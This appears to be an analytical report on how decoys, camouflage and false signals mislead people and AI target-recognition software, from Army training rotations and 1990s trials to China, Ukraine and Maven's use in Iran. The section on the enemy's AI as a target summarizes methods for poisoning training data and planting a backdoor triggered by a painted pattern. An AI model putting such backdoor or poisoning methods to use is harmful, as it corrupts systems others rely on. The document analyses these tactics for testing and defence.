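Opposing forces also use simpler tricks. As a platoon leader with the opposing force in Louisiana, Shaw had a three-man team plant a fake bomb made from a painted air tank and some wires. The visiting convoy halted to wait for bomb disposal specialists, as its procedures required, and did not move for more than 12 hours. The fake only had to look real from a distance, because the rules kept everyone away from it until the specialists arrived.

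Geronimo also adjusted to the 101st's sensors in 2024. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mason Thornal, said that the 101st could sense much more than earlier units, so Geronimo moved its forces one after another to make its main effort harder to identify. This slowed Geronimo down, and it missed chances to cut off and destroy a battalion it had found. A sensor network can therefore help its owner by making the enemy more cautious, even when the enemy conceals itself successfully.

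#### Camouflage against an AI tool

The same rotation provides the only public account of a visiting unit using recognition software against an opposing force's camouflage. The 101st used Shrike, an app developed by Army Futures Command that ran on a small circuit board attached to a drone. Soldiers first flew the drone over Geronimo's motor pool to scan the parked vehicles. On a later flight, according to Major General Brett Sylvia, the division's commander, the software could detect a vehicle under a camouflage net and identify its type from an exposed wheel, a bumper or part of a windshield. It then prepared a request for artillery fire, which a soldier approved or rejected.

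If Sylvia's description is right, a net that leaves a wheel showing offers little protection against such a tool. That would fit the laboratory evidence that image classifiers rely heavily on small local details. An opposing force would then need to cover the wheels too.

The scan of the motor pool made the task easier because Shrike then had to find the same vehicles it had already scanned uncovered. The search area was also small, and few other types of vehicle were likely to be there. An army at war can sometimes get images of uncovered enemy vehicles, as the Maven developers did when Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, but it can't rely on getting them. A fairer trial would have included vehicles that Shrike had never scanned.

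Sylvia told reporters that soldiers using Shrike went from identifying a target to getting rounds on it in less than a minute, compared with an Army standard of five to eight minutes. Sylvia gave no detection rate or precision, and Defense News does not report how many netted vehicles Shrike missed or whether Geronimo put out decoys. The accounts of the other rotations don't describe the opposing force using decoys, camouflage or radio silence against a visiting unit's AI.

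The opposing force's targeting chain may also be changing. In March 2026, Blackhorse officers told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI, like drones and electronic warfare, was a valuable tool as long as plans and organizations stayed simple. A brigade that sets up a decoy command post at Fort Irwin today may therefore have to fool AI software, which Dolan's 2025 account does not mention.

### The Army's plans for drones as deceivers

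Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported on October 13 that deception was emerging as one of the primary tasks for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. Five days earlier, the Army had released *How the Army Fights*, a guide to fighting large campaigns. According to Peck's (2026) summary in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*, the Army should disrupt the enemy's command and control, hit enemy forces with firepower, finish them with ground troops and be able to withstand the response. The Army's announcement, reprinted by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), mentions uncrewed systems and AI tools but not deception.

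The rotations show why drones are useful for sending false signals. They can transmit far from the real unit while moving, and no one has to stay beside a decoy meant to attract artillery. But a small drone can't carry a convincing decoy howitzer. If the enemy sends someone to check the signal's location, as the opposing force at Hohenfels did, the Army would need ground robots or soldiers to place a believable physical decoy there.

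In September 2026, the Pentagon was also seeking AI-generated "personalities" for decoy cellphones, which would imitate real people and fool enemy AI (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones*). The 101st's decoys needed only a plausible name to fool soldiers with scanners during a short fight. Software that tracked the same devices for days could detect that a phone never made calls or never moved with an owner. To fool it, a decoy would have to behave like a phone in use.

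## Controlled trials that score detection against known targets

The organizers of a controlled trial know how often a deception failed because they place the targets and decoys themselves and record every response, whereas officers who describe a deception from a training rotation rarely know this. The US military ran two large controlled trials in the 1990s, one with tank crews and one with aircrews. In both, deception led people to attack the wrong things, but the military published almost none of the numbers. In 2021 an Air Force general gave two numbers from a test of a recognition algorithm, but nobody in that test was trying to deceive the algorithm.

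### What a controlled trial adds

The first advantage is ground truth, which lets the organizers count the misses that soldiers can't report because they never noticed the target.

Repetition matters just as much. Geronimo wasted half of its artillery in Louisiana. If that was three fire missions out of six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Thirty out of sixty would narrow the range to between 37% and 63%. Both ranges are too narrow because they treat each mission as independent, and a gun battery that has fallen for a decoy once may fall for it again an hour later.

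A controlled trial also repeats the task without deception, because people and software make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. Suppose crews waste 20 of every 100 shots on rocks and bushes when there are no decoys, and 45 of every 100 on wrong targets when there are. The decoys then account for roughly 25 of the wasted shots, though an observer who saw only the run with decoys might blame them for all 45.

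### The decoy trial at Fort Hunter Liggett, 1993

In the late 1980s the Army began issuing the Multispectral Close Combat Decoy, which imitated an armored vehicle's appearance and heat. *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys* (Blanks, 1994) cites a price of about $3,500 for a fake Abrams tank, when a real one cost about $3 million. The decoy could fool the eye, a camera or a thermal sight, but its makers had not designed it to fool advanced ground radar or overhead sensors, and a modern drone would often see it from above.

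Blanks, an Army captain, had received a set of the decoys while commanding a tank company in Germany. Many fellow commanders left theirs sealed in the supply room, and a few used them for gunnery practice because they looked so realistic. Blanks took seven to Hohenfels, where the company had to play the opposing force. A visiting task force attacked at night, fired many rounds at the decoys and maneuvered against them, which exposed its flank to the company's real tanks. The task force lost nearly all of its leading armored team.

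This is a rare published case of an opposing force using decoys successfully against a visiting unit, though Blanks mentions no recognition software. The account covers a single night and comes from the person who set the trap. The attackers happened to choose the route the decoys covered.

The Army tested the decoys more rigorously in the spring of 1993 at Fort Hunter Liggett in California. Much of what is public about the trial comes from *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a report by BRTRC, a contractor the Army hired to make the trial's data usable in wargames. The decoys represented the Abrams tank and the Bradley fighting vehicle. BRTRC does not specify whether they were the flat version the Army had already issued or a three-dimensional one it was considering.

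In the first part of the trial, testers set up an array of decoys and had stationary and moving observers look at it from various distances. The observers used the Army's standard visual and infrared sights, by day and by night. For each type of sensor and lighting, the testers collected 50 to 100 valid responses at each of several ranges. They then calculated how often observers detected a target and how often they correctly identified the targets they detected. Both rates generally fell as the range increased.

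With 50 to 100 responses, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 to 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to show a large effect. The margin may be wider if the responses came from a few observers who looked at the same decoys many times, and BRTRC does not give the number of observers.

The second part was a series of mock battles. A platoon of Abrams tanks defended a position against a larger attacking force, whose tanks and Bradleys the Army had altered to represent enemy vehicles. The defenders had decoys in only some of the battles. Analysts established the ground truth from audio and video recordings, presumably by comparing what the crews reported seeing with what was there.

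A classified annex contains the rates at which attackers detected, identified and fired on the decoys. BRTRC's public text reports only that "a large fraction" of the recorded engagements were against decoys and false targets, whether or not the crews could tell decoys from real vehicles. False targets were things that the crews mistook for targets but that nobody had placed to deceive them. BRTRC doesn't give separate shares for the two, so readers can't tell from the public text how much of the wasted fire the decoys caused.

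The battles also produced less usable data than the first part of the trial. BRTRC excluded shots from 30-millimeter cannon, which posed little threat to the defending tanks. That left between 2 and 60 samples in each category for the attacking tanks, and between 0 and 32 for the infantry fighting vehicles. BRTRC discarded the infantry vehicles' results as too weak, but the tank results were strong enough to show that a crew's likelihood of firing varied with whether it had identified the object correctly.

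The testers had no data on whether the attackers changed their route because of the decoys, or on how much time crews lost to confusion. Comments from participants and observers suggested that the decoys had strongly influenced the attackers, as they had at Hohenfels. BRTRC does not report whether the attacking crews knew to expect decoys. If the same crews fought several battles, they would have learned to expect them fairly quickly.

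### Why better identification may not save much ammunition

BRTRC's method for adding decoys to a wargame helps explain how crews can waste fire even when they are fairly good at recognizing fakes. A crew that has detected an object may call it real, call it a decoy or be unsure. It then decides whether to shoot, and it sometimes shoots at things it doubts. Leaving out the later chances of a hit and a kill, the calculation is:

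P(fire) = P(detect) × [P(called real) × P(fire if called real) + P(called decoy) × P(fire if called decoy) + P(unsure) × P(fire if unsure)]

The numbers in this example are invented because the real values are classified. Suppose crews fire at 90% of the objects they call real, 40% of those they are unsure about and 10% of those they call decoys.

| | Real tank | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Crew detects it | 80% | 80% |
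| Having detected it, calls it real | 70% | 50% |
| Having detected it, is unsure | 20% | 30% |
| Having detected it, calls it a decoy | 10% | 20% |
| Overall chance that the crew fires at it | 58% | 47% |

If there are as many decoys as tanks, the decoys draw about 45% of the shots. If better sights then reduce the share of decoys that crews call real from 50% to 20%, and crews are unsure about the rest, the decoys still draw 38% of the shots because crews keep firing at many objects they are unsure about.

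With aided target recognition, the software labels objects and commanders set the rule for firing. A test that scores only the labels can therefore miss much of the effect of deception. A unit that fires on every "possible tank" may waste more ammunition, even with an excellent model, than a unit that uses a mediocre model but waits longer before firing. The unit that waits will, however, let some real tanks escape.

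BRTRC put its method into a computer simulation of tank combat and calculated the loss exchange ratio, the number of enemy vehicles lost for each friendly vehicle lost. It reported that decoys had improved this ratio by 20% to 50% in combat modeling. The ratios from its own simulation were within about 5% of those in the 1993 battles. BRTRC had built the method from the same trial's data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a separate set of battles would have been. BRTRC recommended collecting more data.

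BRTRC also found that two of the Army's standard simulations, Janus and CASTFOREM, allowed a simulated crew to fire at a decoy, but not to mistake a real tank for one, hesitate, or change its plan. BRTRC estimated that leaving out the effects of decoys made the defenders' exchange ratio look 15% to 25% worse than it should. The omissions are real, but BRTRC had some interest in finding a large problem because the Army had hired it to fix problems of this sort.

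They also affect Blanks's thesis, which used results from the same two models. Blanks concluded that decoys help a unit that builds them into its plan, but that otherwise their mere presence may endanger the operation. The models may have understated the decoys' value, since much of their benefit at Hohenfels came from sending the attackers the wrong way, which neither model could represent.

### The joint test against aircraft

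The Pentagon completed a broader trial, the Joint Camouflage, Concealment, and Deception test, in 1995. The U.S. Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (1999), a field manual for company-level leaders, summarizes it in two paragraphs. Crews flew a range of American attack aircraft against several classes of military target in desert, temperate and subarctic conditions, both before and after testers hid or disguised the targets or added decoys.

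According to the manual, these measures "greatly reduced correct target attacks," especially when they included decoys. Aircrews aimed less accurately, and targets were more likely to survive. Each technique helped to some degree, and camouflage and deception worked in every environment the testers tried.

The manual gives no numbers, so "greatly reduced" could mean that correct attacks fell by half or almost to zero. It also doesn't specify whether the same crews flew both sets of attacks. If they did, they would have known the area better the second time, which should have made the targets easier to find. The measured effect would then understate the effect of camouflage on a crew seeing the area for the first time.

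The Army presented the test as the first scientific measurement of these techniques and wrote that the lack of such evidence had kept the US military from widely accepting them. Calling it the first is a little unfair to earlier work such as *Effectiveness of the Camouflaged M60A1 Tank* (Riggs, 1976), which contributed to a larger Army report on a camouflage test. But the joint test covered far more kinds of target and terrain than the trial at Fort Hunter Liggett, and its before-and-after design is a sound way to isolate the effect of deception.

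Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organization of European army commanders, cites the result to support buying more decoys against AI-assisted surveillance. The test is good evidence that deception can mislead a person in an attack aircraft. It is much weaker evidence about software, which can search the same image many times without also having to fly an aircraft. Robitaille also argues that AI image recognition is getting better at telling real equipment from fakes, but gives no detection scores to support this.

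The 1999 manual also advises units to request aerial pictures of their own positions in visible light, infrared and radar, so that they can see themselves as an enemy would. A unit could use these pictures to test a recognition model. It knows where it parked its vehicles and set up its decoys, so it could calculate the model's detection rate and precision without staging a special exercise. The result would be less reliable than that of a planned trial, because the unit might not get comparable pictures of the same vehicles uncovered.

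### The Air Force algorithm that was confidently wrong

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program (originally reported in Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, 2021). The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time."

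Simpson was more worried that the program's confidence score was 90%, and he called it "confidently wrong." He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on using AI to find targets.

Later accounts have made the test sound more like combat than it was. In 2026, Military Times reported the 25% figure as the program's accuracy in "real conditions." Simpson had described only a change in sensor data, with no decoys, camouflage or jamming. A program this inaccurate without enemy interference would be a poor choice for use against an enemy, but the test doesn't measure how well it copes with deception.

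The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed, and any of the three could have caused most of the drop, though people often attribute the failure to the angle. To separate the effects, testers would have to vary one at a time. Testing all eight combinations of two sensors, two angles and either one missile or several would also show whether some changes are harmful only together. The Air Force may have done this, but Simpson did not describe it.

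The 25% is also hard to compare with other scores. Simpson did not say how many images the testers used, or whether "right" meant the share of missiles found (detection rate) or the share of reports that were correct (precision). He indicated that the program had done well earlier but did not give that score, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The mismatch between accuracy and confidence still matters. In a well-calibrated program, about 90 of every 100 reports made at 90% confidence are correct. At the rate Simpson gave, only about 25 would be. An analyst who rejected everything below 80% confidence would have kept nearly all of the errors, because the program assigned them confidence as high as it assigned its correct answers.

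Analysts who must review many boxes quickly will probably start with the highest scores and spend the least time on them, so a badly calibrated program also makes human review less useful. A trial should record each report's confidence score and whether the report was correct, so that testers can detect poor calibration before a unit relies on the scores.

### Distribution shift and deliberate deception

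Engineers call this problem distribution shift, in which the data a model processes in use differ from its training data. When the angle, sensor, season or background changes, the details the model learned to link with each label may disappear or occur with something else. Maven had this problem when its users moved it from deserts to greener and snowier places.

When a classifier's accuracy drops, its confidence scores often become unreliable too. In an ordinary classifier, the score reflects how much better one label fits than the others. If the only choices are "missile launcher" and "truck," a strange object may get a high score because it looks a little more like a launcher. An analyst can't tell from the score that the training data contained nothing similar. Engineers can build separate checks for unfamiliar images, but those checks also need testing in the conditions where soldiers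 will use them.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted in Defense One, attributes this brittleness to training sets with too many pictures of one type or from one viewpoint. A company that builds self-driving cars can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians, but armies find the problem hard to fix because few people can photograph a Russian or Chinese missile launcher from every side. Militaries may have plenty of overhead images and few from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real data.

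Camouflage and decoys exploit a model's training in different ways. A net makes a real howitzer look unlike the howitzers in the training set, which is a distribution shift that the enemy causes on purpose. A good decoy looks so much like the training pictures that the model is likely to classify it as real. The model might be highly confident about the decoy and not detect the howitzer at all.

The two problems may therefore need different fixes. Training on more pictures of howitzers under nets should help the model with camouflage, but it won't necessarily help with decoys. It could even make the model more likely to be fooled by them, if it learns to accept a few visible parts as enough evidence of a howitzer. Developers would want to test each new version on both camouflaged vehicles and decoys, because if they measured only how many hidden vehicles it found, they could mistake a less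 selective model for a better one.

### What retraining and another sensor can recover

In the laboratory study by Stein and colleagues, retraining with artificial camouflage recovered about 44% of the score the detector had lost on camouflaged vehicles. That is a good result for a method based on editing images, but more than half of the loss remained. The result concerns camouflage in photographs, so it doesn't show how often the retrained detector would mistake a decoy for a real target or how it would perform on thermal or radar images.

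Hyperspectral sensors can help identify some decoys because they measure something the deceiver may not have copied. They record light in hundreds of narrow bands, and materials that look the same to the eye can reflect those bands differently. In the thesis *The Utility of Hyperspectral Data to Detect and Discriminate Actual and Decoy Target Vehicles*, Navy lieutenant Bergman found that hyperspectral data could distinguish real Humvees from decoys in natural grass. One analysis technique avoided misidentifications better than another.

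The thesis is evidence that the method can work in one setting, a field of grass, which is an easier background than a town or a wood full of wrecked vehicles. According to Robitaille, hyperspectral systems were still experimental in 2025 and too expensive for widespread use on drones. An army might therefore keep them for checking important targets that cheaper cameras have already found.

Near-infrared sensors, which detect light just beyond what people can see, can expose some camouflage in a similar way. Living plants reflect this light strongly in certain bands, but cut branches stop doing so as they wilt. The U.S. Army's manual warns that old foliage can eventually draw attention to a vehicle instead of hiding it. The Army's standard nets imitate the reflection of living plants, so a near-infrared sensor would help more against improvised camouflage than against these nets.

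The choice of second sensor also depends on what the decoy imitates. A thermal sight could expose a dummy that is only painted, but the decoy at Fort Hunter Liggett imitated both appearance and heat. BRTRC's classified annex breaks the results down by sensor, which would show how well the decoys worked against each one. To measure how much the two sensors help together, testers would also need to know whether the same decoys fooled both. They could find out by viewing each decoy and each real vehicle through both sensors from the same place and recording the paired results.

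## Reports from war and from other armies' exercises

The organizers of a controlled trial choose the decoys, so the results are most useful if a real enemy would use similar ones. Reports from China and Ukraine suggest that the false signals and dummy guns in American exercises are realistic. Public accounts of those exercises describe deception on a much smaller scale than in Ukraine, where decoys have reportedly made up half of some drone attacks. They also describe no attempt to corrupt an AI model's training data, a tactic Chinese military writers recommend. Most of the detailed foreign accounts describe people being fooled, and the one that attributes a failure to AI doesn't describe the software's error.

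### The decoy guns at Zhurihe

Zhurihe, in Inner Mongolia, is China's largest training base and its closest equivalent to Fort Irwin. Its resident opposing force, nicknamed the Wolves of Zhurihe, is structured like an American combined arms brigade, according to *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a report by the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM). The Chinese military calls its own side Red, after the old Red Army, and the enemy Blue.

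Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, by Singer and Graham (2025), opens with a night battle at the base. Blue's artillery seemed to destroy Red's guns in waves. When Blue started moving to avoid return fire, exercise control stopped the fight and revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander later said he had put out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins," which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and "AI-assisted targeting" had led it to fire at them, and its fire gave away its own guns' positions.

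The visiting force therefore deceived the opposing force with much the same trick that TWZ described an American brigade using in Germany. The reported loss covers only Blue's fire units.

An exercise like this probably took place, because Zhurihe exists to host such exercises and the trick is familiar. But the article does not date the exercise or name either unit, so it is hard to check against other accounts. The explanation also comes from the commander who set the trap, and a win over Blue was once rare enough to be worth advertising. According to Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015), only one visiting brigade beat Blue in 2014, and that brigade took 50% casualties.

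The claim about AI is the weakest part of the story because the article does not name the software or describe what it did. A recognition model may have labeled the decoys as guns, or analysts may have identified them and used the software only to assign weapons. Chinese units do train with similar software. Singer and Graham's *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (2025) describes an exercise in which a system from the state arms company Norinco used drone data to track targets and plan strikes. That makes the use of AI at Zhurihe plausible, but it is not evidence that an algorithm mistook a decoy for a gun.

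Popular Science reported in 2015 that the exercise's moderators told Blue where the visiting forces were. Decoys would be of little use against an opponent given those locations, so if the newer story is accurate, the rules have presumably changed.

### What the Chinese press reports about training

Chinese military newspapers do report failures. PLA Daily (2021), the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described an artillery crew that failed a camouflage test it had always passed. The crew used a quick-assembly camouflage frame that a sergeant in its brigade had designed about four years earlier. The frame had helped hide all the brigade's guns from reconnaissance in one exercise, and crews had relied on it in tests ever since. This time the assessors' drone took infrared pictures that showed the gun's engine under the net.

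The crew experimented for a month, found a solution and passed. Its leader later wondered whether the brigade would have kept using the frame indefinitely if the assessors had not changed the test. The assessors judged the frame by looking at pictures, both while it fooled them and after it stopped doing so. For years those pictures had been ordinary photographs, so passing had shown only that the frame worked against an ordinary camera.

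Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025) found that articles about problems in small units each explained how the unit had "solved" the problem, but none discussed how the solution had spread to the rest of the force. The Strategic Studies Institute's *The PLA's Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase* adds that one of PLA Daily's core functions is to present good practice for other units to copy. An editor with that job has little reason to invent an embarrassing weakness, but does have a reason to report that it was fixed. The failures described in these articles are therefore probably more reliable than the solutions.

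Xinmin Evening News (2025), a Shanghai daily, describes an opposing-force battalion that fought its first exercise in 2018 and was anxious not to lose. When Red attacked, some of the battalion's vehicles began to move, but one crew stayed hidden in a carefully chosen spot and later ambushed several Red vehicles. The exercise directors still criticized the whole battalion because it had not used the tactics it should have and had not given the visiting troops a proper test. The soldiers then studied foreign armies harder.

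American opposing forces could have the same problem. Blackhorse could hide its vehicles well and still be a poor guide to how a Chinese brigade would hide its own. A separate T2COM assessment (2026) suggests that copying Chinese equipment accurately at the training centers may make the training more realistic. Accurate copies would also make the exercises a fairer test of recognition models.

Defense One reports that in August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills and made pilots tell them apart. This comes closer to measuring deception than anything in the public accounts of Project Convergence, because whoever set out the targets knew which were fake. However, the article gives no scores, and pilots rather than AI sorted the targets.

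### The enemy's AI as a target

In May 2025, PLA Daily set out a plan for defeating an enemy's military AI by attacking its data, its algorithms and its computing power at the same time. Defense One summarizes the methods:

- **Data:** Coatings and emitters make a vehicle look like a different one to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and can even imitate its engine vibration. Attackers also slip corrupted examples into the data.
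- **Algorithms:** Specially designed inputs exploit a model's weak points and send it on fruitless searches.
- **Computing power:** Missiles or hackers attack data centers and communication links, or electronic noise gives the computers more than they can process.

Much of the first item is ordinary camouflage and decoy work, which American units already practice. Corrupting the data is different because it can happen long before a battle. If an enemy gets pictures of missile launchers labeled as trucks into a model's training set, the model may learn to ignore launchers. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until it sees a particular pattern, such as a shape painted on a roof. Tests would show good accuracy unless they included the pattern. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists both methods. An opposing force in the desert can't use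 either on a finished model, so testers would have to tamper with a copy of the training data months in advance.

The Chinese plan also differs from American doctrine by treating the enemy's machines as targets in their own right. The official American principles, listed in *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), state that deception should aim at the enemy's decision-maker. The enemy's sensors are normally a way of getting false information to that person. With decoys, the difference matters little in practice, because a model's error still reaches a commander. But an attack on computing power can succeed without deceiving anyone, since it only has to delay the model's output.

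Chinese writers worry about their own AI as well. PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on large amounts of data were still fragile when someone poisoned the data. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI. Some pointed out that enemy camouflage and deception leave an army with a mix of true and false data that is hard to verify. Takagi concludes that the PLA is well aware of AI's limits and is betting on it anyway.

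In April 2025, the newspaper proposed adding deception to simulations so that commanders practice overruling a machine that gives bad advice. This is a good idea for any army, and it would produce useful data if instructors recorded the wrong advice and how many officers followed it.

All of this shows what Chinese officers want to do, but it is much weaker evidence of what their units can do. A January 2026 article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, went further and reported that AI-driven electronic warfare was moving from theory into use, according to a summary by Chinascope. The summary also says such methods can make an opponent waste firepower on decoys. But the party has an interest in making China's forces look advanced, and such publicity could also serve as deception if it led American commanders to distrust software that works.

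A military may have a reason to publicize its own simulated defeat. *The Humble Brag*, from the British defense institute RUSI, discusses a Chinese simulation in which American missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. RUSI thinks the published defeat hinted at advanced electronic warfare capabilities and raises questions about the PLA's transparency and messaging.

### Decoys and false voices in Ukraine

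In Ukraine, the people who set up a deception can sometimes watch it work. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a night in January 2025 at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk, in the east of the country. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench the next day, but the staff did not know whether the Russians already held it. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to search the trench.

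The call fooled people and drew out a patrol rather than gunfire. It also worked as reconnaissance, because the reaction showed who held the position. Maurin's unit used the same trick in later fighting, pretending to hold ground while it evacuated survivors from elsewhere.

Maurin, who now runs a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should aim deception at the enemy's automated sensing and classification as well as at its commanders. Maurin does not cite Pokrovsk as proof and calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result."

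Ukrainian forces also used false voices in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region. Ryan and Singer report that drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines, where they played recordings of Ukrainian soldiers. Dozens of ground robots, with drones overhead, then attacked where the Russians did not expect it and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line. It is hard to know how much the loudspeakers contributed, because the Russians were also facing an assault by robots for what Ryan and Singer describe as the first time.

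#### Drones that exist to be shot at

The clearest case of decoys drawing fire comes from Russia's air attacks on Ukraine, which have included unarmed drones since 2024. Two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes a small drone look more like an armed one. Maurin cites press reports that decoys made up 50% of the swarms.

Decoy drones fool radar and so mislead the crews who decide what to shoot. The accounts do not establish whether the drones also fooled a classification algorithm. A crew may also fire at a drone it suspects is a decoy, because letting an armed one through would be so dangerous.

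A Russian decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A $500,000 missile fired at a decoy therefore costs Ukraine at least 50 times what the decoy cost Russia. Part of Ukraine's response was to develop cheaper interceptors, including the Sting, a drone that costs about $2,500. If a Sting brings down a $10,000 decoy, Russia loses more money than Ukraine does, so the cheaper interceptors help even if Ukrainian radar still can't tell decoys from armed drones. Ukraine also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defenses. It had made these changes by October 2026, about two years after the Russian decoys became common, though individual units may have adjusted much sooner.

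Software might adapt as well. Maurin hypothesizes that a decoy's signature works best when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake. This fits the laboratory finding that retraining recovers part of the detection performance lost to camouflage. Air decoys also supply confirmed examples, because they come down on the defender's territory. The wreckage is probably one reason why there are estimates of how many air decoys Russia uses but hardly any estimates for ground decoys.

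#### Wooden launchers and an inflatable submarine

There is much less evidence for ground decoys. Haixia Dushibao (2024), a Chinese regional newspaper relaying Western reports, writes that Russia considered Ukraine's HIMARS, which are American truck-mounted rocket launchers, such a serious threat that it fired expensive ballistic and cruise missiles at them. Ukraine took advantage of this by building wooden and inflatable copies.

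Neither side has much reason to publish an honest count of the Ukrainian decoys that Russia hit. A Russian crew that destroys a wooden truck can report a destroyed launcher, and may believe it. Ukraine benefits from that mistake and has reason not to correct it. The most successful deceptions may therefore be missing from the public record or listed there as successful Russian strikes.

The same newspaper reports that satellite photographs showed an inflatable model of a Kilo-class submarine beside a repair yard at Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. Sutton, a Western submarine specialist, publicly identified it as a fake, which must have made it less useful as a decoy. He said Russia could use it to lure future Ukrainian attacks.

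It is less clear whether the model ever fooled Ukraine. The Ukrainian military said it sank a real submarine, the Rostov-on-Don, in an attack on Sevastopol on August 2, 2024. Outsiders already doubted this because an earlier attack had badly damaged the submarine, and the photographs of the model increased their doubts. But the model's presence at the yard doesn't prove that Ukraine hit the model. The inflatable model was public knowledge by September 2, when the newspaper published its story, so any advantage it had in August may have lasted only a few weeks.

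#### Ukrainian operators in Estonia

Ukrainian drone operators reportedly brought some of this experience to NATO in 2025, when they played the enemy at Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia. The NATO units they faced had apparently done little to conceal themselves. Such an exercise can teach soldiers to take drones seriously, but high losses would be weak evidence that recognition software works, because a drone pilot can find an uncovered vehicle in a field without it. To test the software, observers would need to record which vehicles it marked and which ones the pilots found by eye, and to repeat the exercise against units that hid properly.

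### More than 1,000 targets in Iran

The war with Iran is the largest known use of Maven. According to CSIS, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which works out to an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, and planners had probably prepared some targets before the war, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent checking each one.

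Some of the speed now comes from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson that these models had made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. A former Maven technology chief told her that they can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. Those patterns could help expose a decoy, such as a "launcher" that never moves and that no truck ever visits. But if the enemy arranges its decoys like a real unit, the model might report a missile battery where an analyst would have seen only a few doubtful shapes.

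The number of strikes doesn't show which of these happened more often. American forces would have hit about 10 wrong targets in the first day if 1% of the targets were wrong, and about 100 if 10% were wrong. The reported total would be the same in both cases, because a strike on an inflatable launcher still counts as a strike on a target. The figure also leaves out every real launcher that Maven failed to find. The phrase "help strike" is also unclear about what Maven did. It may have found an object in an image, or it may only have matched a weapon to a building that analysts had identified years earlier.

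CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," partly because people check the AI's labels. It gives no error rate from the war to support this and does not discuss Iranian decoys. Its account draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Manson's reporting. These are good sources for how the system works, but the demonstrations and Palantir's documents are less likely to cover its mistakes in detail.

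The best-known possible error is a deadly strike on a school in Iran. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a March 2026 Military Times report that the strike had cast a shadow over the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. The strike alone does not show that a recognition model failed. Old intelligence about a building, a wrong coordinate or a commander's decision could lead to the same result, and retraining a model would not fix any of these.

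Witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026 focused on the people who approve the strikes. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person pressing it often lacks the time or information to challenge the machine's recommendation. A good decoy makes the recommendation even harder to challenge, because the picture on the screen supports it.

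Iran's forces are in the best position to know how many of the 1,000 targets were decoys or empty buildings, if anyone kept count, but they would gain from exaggerating the number. The Pentagon can examine images taken after each strike, but it has reason to keep its mistakes secret, and the images may not show that a burned launcher was a wooden decoy.

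## Why exercise results can overstate or understate AI performance

Targeting software's score in an exercise depends on the range, the crews and the record-keeping as well as on the software. Almost any detector looks good when the targets are a few tanks parked in an empty desert, and a good one can look useless if a radio fails. Published results from American events probably overstate how well the software copes with deception, mainly because organizers mention decoys at so few of those events.

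### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a range holds 20 howitzers and 50 other objects that a detector might mistake for them, such as trucks, sheds and boulders. The detector finds 90% of the howitzers and mistakes 1% of the other objects for howitzers. On average it makes 18 correct reports and 0.5 false ones, so its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 18 out of 18.5, or 97%.

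Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it. In the fifth row, a second sensor checks every report and passes 90% of the howitzers, 25% of the decoys and 10% of the other false reports. In the last row, the enemy has built the decoys to fool both sensors, and the second sensor passes 80% of them.

| Conditions | Howitzers reported | Decoys reported | Other false reports | Detection rate | Precision |
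|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 other objects | 18 | 0 | 0.5 | 90% | 97% |
| 1,000 other objects | 18 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 64% |
| 40 decoys, of which the detector accepts 80% | 18 | 32 | 10 | 90% | 30% |
| Camouflage cuts detection to 50% | 10 | 32 | 10 | 50% | 19% |
| A second sensor checks each report | 9 | 8 | 1 | 45% | 50% |
| Decoys built to fool both sensors | 9 | 25.6 | 1 | 45% | 25% |

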